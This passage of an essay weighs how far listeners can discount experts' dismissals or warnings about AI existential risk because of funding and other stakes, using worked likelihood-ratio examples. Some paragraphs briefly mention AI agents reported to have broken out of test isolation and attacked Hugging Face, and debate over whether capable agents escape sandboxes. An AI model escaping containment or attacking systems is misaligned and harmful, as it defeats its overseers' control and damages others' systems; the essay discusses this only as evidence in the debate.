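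But Gebru also described how AI might kill many people. The interviewer had asked about a reported case in which a US military AI system mistook an ordinary merchant ship for one carrying nuclear material, and officers discovered the error just before boarding the ship. Gebru said that a mistake like this could start a war between two countries and put everyone's life in danger. She blamed the "machine god" story for leading people to trust unreliable systems with such decisions. So although she rejects existential risk, she fears a catastrophe caused by AI that is too stupid, not the overly capable AI that safety researchers mostly fear.

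If Gebru and Khlaaf are right about the break-in, competent isolation should largely stop such escapes, whereas many safety researchers expect more capable agents to get out of even well-built test environments. Later incidents could show who is right, if investigators trusted by both sides report how good the isolation was. Gebru doesn't trust METR because, she says, effective altruists fund it and move in the same circles as the people it evaluates. She wants experienced cybersecurity experts to do the checking.

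## How much to discount a dismissal

A safety researcher could distrust Gebru because of who funds DAIR, just as Gebru distrusts METR because of its funders. A listener who ignored everyone with a stake would have few experts left to learn from. Goldman's *Experts* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Interests are only one of the five, but Goldman notes that they are often among the easiest for an outsider to discover, which may be why people rely on them so much.

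### Separating what can be checked from what needs trust

Suppose a fairness researcher tells a parliamentary committee that extinction by AI is science fiction, that companies use the idea to sell their products, and that no AI system attacks anything unless its operators tell it to. A committee member can check the claim about companies against their speeches and lobbying records. The break-in at Hugging Face is evidence against the claim about operators, whoever makes it. If the researcher gives no reason for calling extinction science fiction, the member has to take that claim on trust, so it is the only one the member needs to discount for the researcher's stake.

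The member should check a claim before discounting it. Once the member has confirmed that a lobbying record is accurate, a foundation grant is no reason to trust it less.

Checking an argument takes skill, however. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes it as extremely unpromising for novices to settle an expert dispute by assessing the issue themselves, because the experts' training gives them a large advantage. Goldman suggests that a listener who can't judge the evidence can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. He treats this as an inconclusive sign of greater expertise, and gives much less weight to quick, smooth delivery, which people can practise.

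The committee member could therefore ask the fairness researcher about the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and ask a safety researcher how anyone can estimate the probability of an event that has never happened. Hearing both also protects the member against an expert who tells the truth but leaves out awkward facts, since the other expert is likely to mention them.

### One dismissal in numbers

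The remaining dismissal is "science fiction". How much an expert's statement should change a listener's mind depends on its likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that the expert would make the statement if existential risk from AI is negligible, divided by the probability that they would make it if the risk is not negligible. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

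A hypothetical critic with no stake in the question dismisses the risk 90% of the time if it is negligible and 30% of the time if it is serious. The likelihood ratio of a dismissal is therefore 90 divided by 30, or 3. If a listener first thought it 50% likely that the risk was negligible, which is odds of 1 to 1, the dismissal multiplies those odds by 3. The listener should now think it 75% likely.

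A second critic would lose allies and donors by admitting that the risk is serious, and so would dismiss it 60% of the time even if it were serious. The ratio falls to 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, and the same listener moves only to 60%, a shift of 10 percentage points compared with 25 for the first critic.

If the second critic's stake were strong enough to produce a dismissal 90% of the time whether or not the risk was real, the ratio would be 1 and the listener would stay at 50%. Discounting a dismissal can only bring listeners back towards what they believed before the critic spoke, so it gives them no reason to think the risk is real.

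The discount matters most to people who are undecided. Someone who thought it 90% likely that the risk was negligible would go to 96% after hearing the first critic, or 93% after hearing the second instead, which is only a small difference. Someone who started at 10% would go to 25% or 14%.

### When a critic concedes the risk

Courts are more willing to believe people who say things that hurt their own interests. American courts generally exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that harmed the person who made them, if that person can't testify. Under the rule, as quoted by the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, the statement must have been so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In an earlier opinion, from 1981, the same court wrote that judges often have to examine the circumstances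 closely to decide whether a statement meets this test.

By the same reasoning, a critic who concedes that existential risk is serious, and loses friends for it, should be more convincing than an outsider who says the same. This follows from the arithmetic only under certain conditions. The table assumes that critics either dismiss the risk or concede it, but most scholars in AI ethics do neither.

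| Critic | Dismisses a negligible risk | Dismisses a serious risk | Ratio of a dismissal | Ratio of a concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 90% | 30% | 3 | 7 |
| Stake adds mistaken dismissals only | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 4 |
| Stake silences all worries equally | 94% | 60% | 1.6 | 7 |
| Stake silences weak worries most | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 20 |

The critic with no stake concedes the risk 70% of the time when it is serious and 10% of the time when it is negligible, so a concession has a ratio of 7 in favour of the risk being serious. In the second row, the stake cuts the rate of correct concessions to 40% but leaves the rate of mistaken ones at 10%. The ratio falls to 4, so this critic's concession is weaker evidence than the unbiased critic's, even though it was harder to make.

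But a stake would presumably discourage mistaken concessions as well as correct ones. *A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, distinguishes evidence from a witness's report of it and notes that false reports may be more likely in one direction than the other. The third row applies this idea to a critic who forms an honest opinion and then decides whether to voice it. If fear of the consequences silences the same fraction of well-founded and unfounded worries, mistaken concessions fall to about 6%, and a concession is exactly as strong evidence as one from a critic with no stake.

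The concession counts for more only if the stake makes the critic demand better evidence before speaking. In the last row, the critic won't risk a career on weak evidence, so mistaken concessions fall to 2%. The ratio is then 40 divided by 2, or 20, which would move an undecided listener to 95% confidence that the risk is serious.

The weight a concession deserves depends on what the scholar gave up by making it and the reasons they offered. AI ethics scholars who accept Kasirzadeh's cumulative kind of existential risk give up little, so their concession deserves no extra weight. When Narayanan dropped the distraction argument, he gave up a point that had been useful to people who share his scepticism. His admission deserves more weight, but only on the question of distraction, because he conceded nothing about the probability of extinction.

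### Ten critics and one source

A listener usually hears from more than one critic. If ten critics with a stake in the question reach their judgements independently, each dismissal multiplies the odds that they are right by 1.5. Together they multiply the odds by about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power), which would move an undecided listener to 98%. But if nine of them are repeating the tenth, the odds should be multiplied by 1.5 only once, which would move the listener to 60%.

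Goldman proves this with the same kind of ratio. When two people agree, the listener multiplies the first person's ratio by a second one, which is the probability that the second person agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that they agree if it is false. A blind follower agrees in both cases, so the second ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 for a follower who agrees 40% of the time whether the first person is right or wrong. The second person's agreement adds evidence only if they would have been more likely to object had the first person been wrong.

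People can depend on each other in this way without having met. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett imagines a woman, Dawn, who can tell a chicken's sex from its head movements, while millions of others go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. When Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, Barnett argues that an onlooker should give the two answers equal odds, because the millions have all used one method. Critics who learned in the same few departments to reject any harm that nobody has observed are in a similar position, so a listener who hears them agree learns mainly what result their method gives.

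Other philosophers think this gives the followers too little credit. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose objection Barnett discusses, points out that people often check a source before relying on it. If a student makes sure a classmate is good at logic before copying their exam answer, the copying gives an onlooker some evidence about the classmate.

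If each of the nine followers among the ten critics had checked the source well enough to contribute a ratio of 1.1, the combined ratio would be about 3.5 and an undecided listener would move to 78%. Two signs of how much checking went on are whether the critics cite evidence of their own or all cite the same two papers, and whether they have ever disagreed with the person they follow.

How much to discount a dismissal also depends on how the critic was selected. Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, notes that a wise juror knows lawyers will find experts who support their side, and may discount the experts' testimony without suspecting any of them of bias. A television producer who wants someone to rebut an extinction warning will find one whether the risk is negligible or serious, so a critic's presence on the programme is almost no evidence either way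 (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). The number of signatories on an open letter is also hard to interpret unless we know how many people refused to sign.

### How discounts go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat a motive as a refutation. Learning that a critic's institute depends on the Ford Foundation would justify concluding that the critic is wrong only if the critic were more likely to dismiss the risk when it is serious than when it is negligible. A company that secretly knew its product was deadly might behave like that because it would have more to hide, but an academic without inside knowledge has no such reason.

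People seem to overreact when someone points out a conflict of interest. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 students short scientific claims, some followed by a criticism, and asked them to rate their support for each claim on a six-point scale. One claim was that a chemical in a foot powder reduced the risk of some cancers. Learning of a conflict of interest, such as the scientist's years of paid consulting for the powder's maker, lowered support by an average of 0.59 points, compared with 0.63 for a flaw in the research, such as the lack of a control group, and 0.70 for fabricated data. The differences between these three drops were not statistically significant. Since a consultant's study may still be sound and a study with fabricated data supports nothing, the students probably discounted the consultants too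 much or the frauds too little.

People may hardly notice a scientist's vested interest when nobody points it out. Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, showed readers short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. In half the articles, the second scientist had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that makes diet pills. This made some difference to 105 students, but largely didn't affect a group recruited online or a sample of the Australian public. An article about an extinction warning that quotes a critic near the end has much the same form, so most of its readers probably don't discount the critic's view at all. However, the experiment used articles on politically neutral subjects, and readers may be more suspicious of an opponent in a quarrel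 they care about.

Another mistake is to count a stake twice. A listener might halve the critic's ratio from 3 to 1.5 because the critic's institute needs foundation money, then halve it again because the critic's salary comes from the same grant. The ratio is now 0.75, so the listener's belief that the risk is negligible falls from 50% to 43%. The dismissal has made the listener more worried about extinction, which suggests the calculation is wrong. The listener should estimate once how often this critic, with everything they have to gain and lose, would dismiss a serious risk.

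Readers can also easily misjudge which way a critic's stake pushes. A specialist in testing models who dismisses existential risk may be turning down money from safety funders. Suppose the prospect of that money lowers the specialist's chance of dismissing a negligible risk from 90% to 60%, and of dismissing a serious one from 30% to 10%. A dismissal is then six times as likely if the risk is negligible as if it is serious, so a listener who starts at 50% should become 86% confident that the risk is negligible. A listener who assumed that every critic gains from dismissal would have reached only 60%.

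Even when the direction of a bias is clear, something else may cancel it out. Ballantyne discusses a father who thinks his son played best in a music contest. We would normally ignore him, but perhaps not if he judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favour his own students. For a critic, tenure or a record of publishing findings that embarrassed their own funders could do the same. Ballantyne therefore thinks that to discount someone for bias, a listener needs reason to believe that the stake usually distorts judgements of this kind, that this person has the stake, and that nothing the listener knows of counteracts it. Few of the people who accuse critics or safety researchers of being swayed by money show all three.

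### The same test for the other camp

The day after the extinction statement of May 2023, Thomas Dietterich told VentureBeat that the organisations warning of existential risk get their funding "precisely by convincing donors" that the danger is real. He named four, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. He didn't question anyone's sincerity, and he said that researchers like him also get money by convincing funders, in their case government agencies and companies, that better AI will bring benefits.

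The calculation for these organisations mirrors the one for the critics. A safety researcher with no stake might warn of a risk 90% of the time if it is serious and 30% of the time if it is negligible. If the researcher runs an organisation that would close if donors stopped fearing extinction, the 30% might rise to 60%. The ratio between the two rates then falls from 3 to 1.5, and a warning moves an undecided listener to only 60% confidence that the risk is serious, rather than 75%.

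The usual reply is that many people held this view before there was any money in it. Besides the record of Dario Amodei's 2013 debate, Alexander cites a 2017 interview in which Amodei, then an OpenAI employee, already feared that companies racing to build the technology first would neglect safety. This is a good answer to the claim that such people invented the danger to raise funds. It answers Dietterich less well, because he was talking about organisations rather than individuals. Even if every founder was sincere, donors chose which organisations would grow, and they presumably chose those that had convinced them.

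An early statement still deserves more weight than a later one. Amodei's warning in 2013 and Gebru's opinion in 2015, if she remembers it correctly, need no discount for stakes they acquired later. Their statements in 2026 partly repeat these earlier views, and add something only because either of them could have changed their mind as the evidence came in.

Some people on the safety side have also spoken against their own interests. According to Alexander, when Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also says that Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions by leaving Anthropic. Risking or giving up that much money is strong evidence that they meant what they said, but they could still be wrong about the future. Kokotajlo has since started a nonprofit that warns about AI,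 so his warnings no longer go against his interests.

Listeners who discount only one camp's claims shift their conclusion toward the other camp. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is negligible, then hears a dismissal from a critic and a warning from the head of a safety organisation. Both speakers have a stake in the answer. Their statements point in opposite directions, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3 at face value and 1.5 after a proper discount. If the listener discounts both, the probability that the risk is negligible stays at 50%. It rises to 67% if the listener discounts only the warning, and falls to 33% if the listener discounts only the dismissal.

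Writers on every side make this mistake. *Exaggerated fear of AI is causing real harm*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists what individuals, nonprofits and legislators gain by spreading fear. Its example of the harm comes from pupils taking courses by Kira Learning. That company is backed by the investment firm AI Fund, which has its own reason to want pupils less afraid. Alexander argues in an essay that profit doesn't explain the warnings, then mentions in passing that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

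For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) collected more than 10,000 tweets and traced much of the September campaign against safety groups to accounts with ties to the AI industry, its political organisations and the White House. Johnston accepts that well-funded safety groups deserve scepticism too, and concludes that the accusation applies to the accusers as well as their targets. That may well be true, but the accusers' funding is no reason to think the safety groups' funding is harmless.

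We are bad at noticing when we do this ourselves. Ballantyne reviews psychological research that finds people see bias in others much more readily than in themselves, partly because they judge others by behaviour but themselves by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. In one experiment, American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in the American president's actions than students who supported it did. Ballantyne compares us to a pilot at high altitude who may be short of oxygen but will feel clear-headed either way, and so needs an instrument to find out. A listener can make a similar check by writing down the percentages for a certain kind of job or grant before learning which side the speaker is on.

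### Percentages nobody can measure

The obvious objection is that nobody knows how often a critic would dismiss a serious risk. In medicine, researchers can sometimes count comparable judgements. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. These figures don't give a likelihood ratio, because the companies may have tested better drugs, and calculating one would require knowing which drugs worked. Researchers can't count how often critics dismiss a serious extinction risk, because human extinction can't happen repeatedly under different conditions.

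A listener also cannot borrow the numbers from an expert. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022) criticises the practice of having forensic scientists calculate a likelihood ratio for others to use. The scientist's ratio depends on personal assumptions, so a juror who adopts it must accept all of them without question. By the same argument, a reader who thinks that tenured professors are hard to influence should replace the 60% in the example above with a lower figure.

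But a rough range is often enough. Suppose a reader is sure only that a critic with a stake would dismiss a negligible risk between 80% and 95% of the time, and a serious one between 40% and 80% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is then between 1 and about 2.4, so after one unexplained dismissal, a reader who began undecided should be 50% to 70% confident that the risk is negligible. The dismissal shouldn't nearly convince the reader or make them more worried.

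Writing down the percentages also shows where two readers disagree. If one thinks that critics with a stake would dismiss a serious risk 40% of the time and the other thinks 80%, they can look for evidence that would narrow the gap, such as whether AI ethics scholars' answers in anonymous surveys differ from the public statements they sign. They can also check past predictions whose outcomes are now known. Goldman points out that only experts can work out today whether there will be an eclipse in a certain town in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can see it. Predictions about whether AI agents will break out of well-isolated tests can be checked much sooner. If people from both camps write down their predictions now, listeners can later judge them partly on their records and rely less on guesses about their motives.
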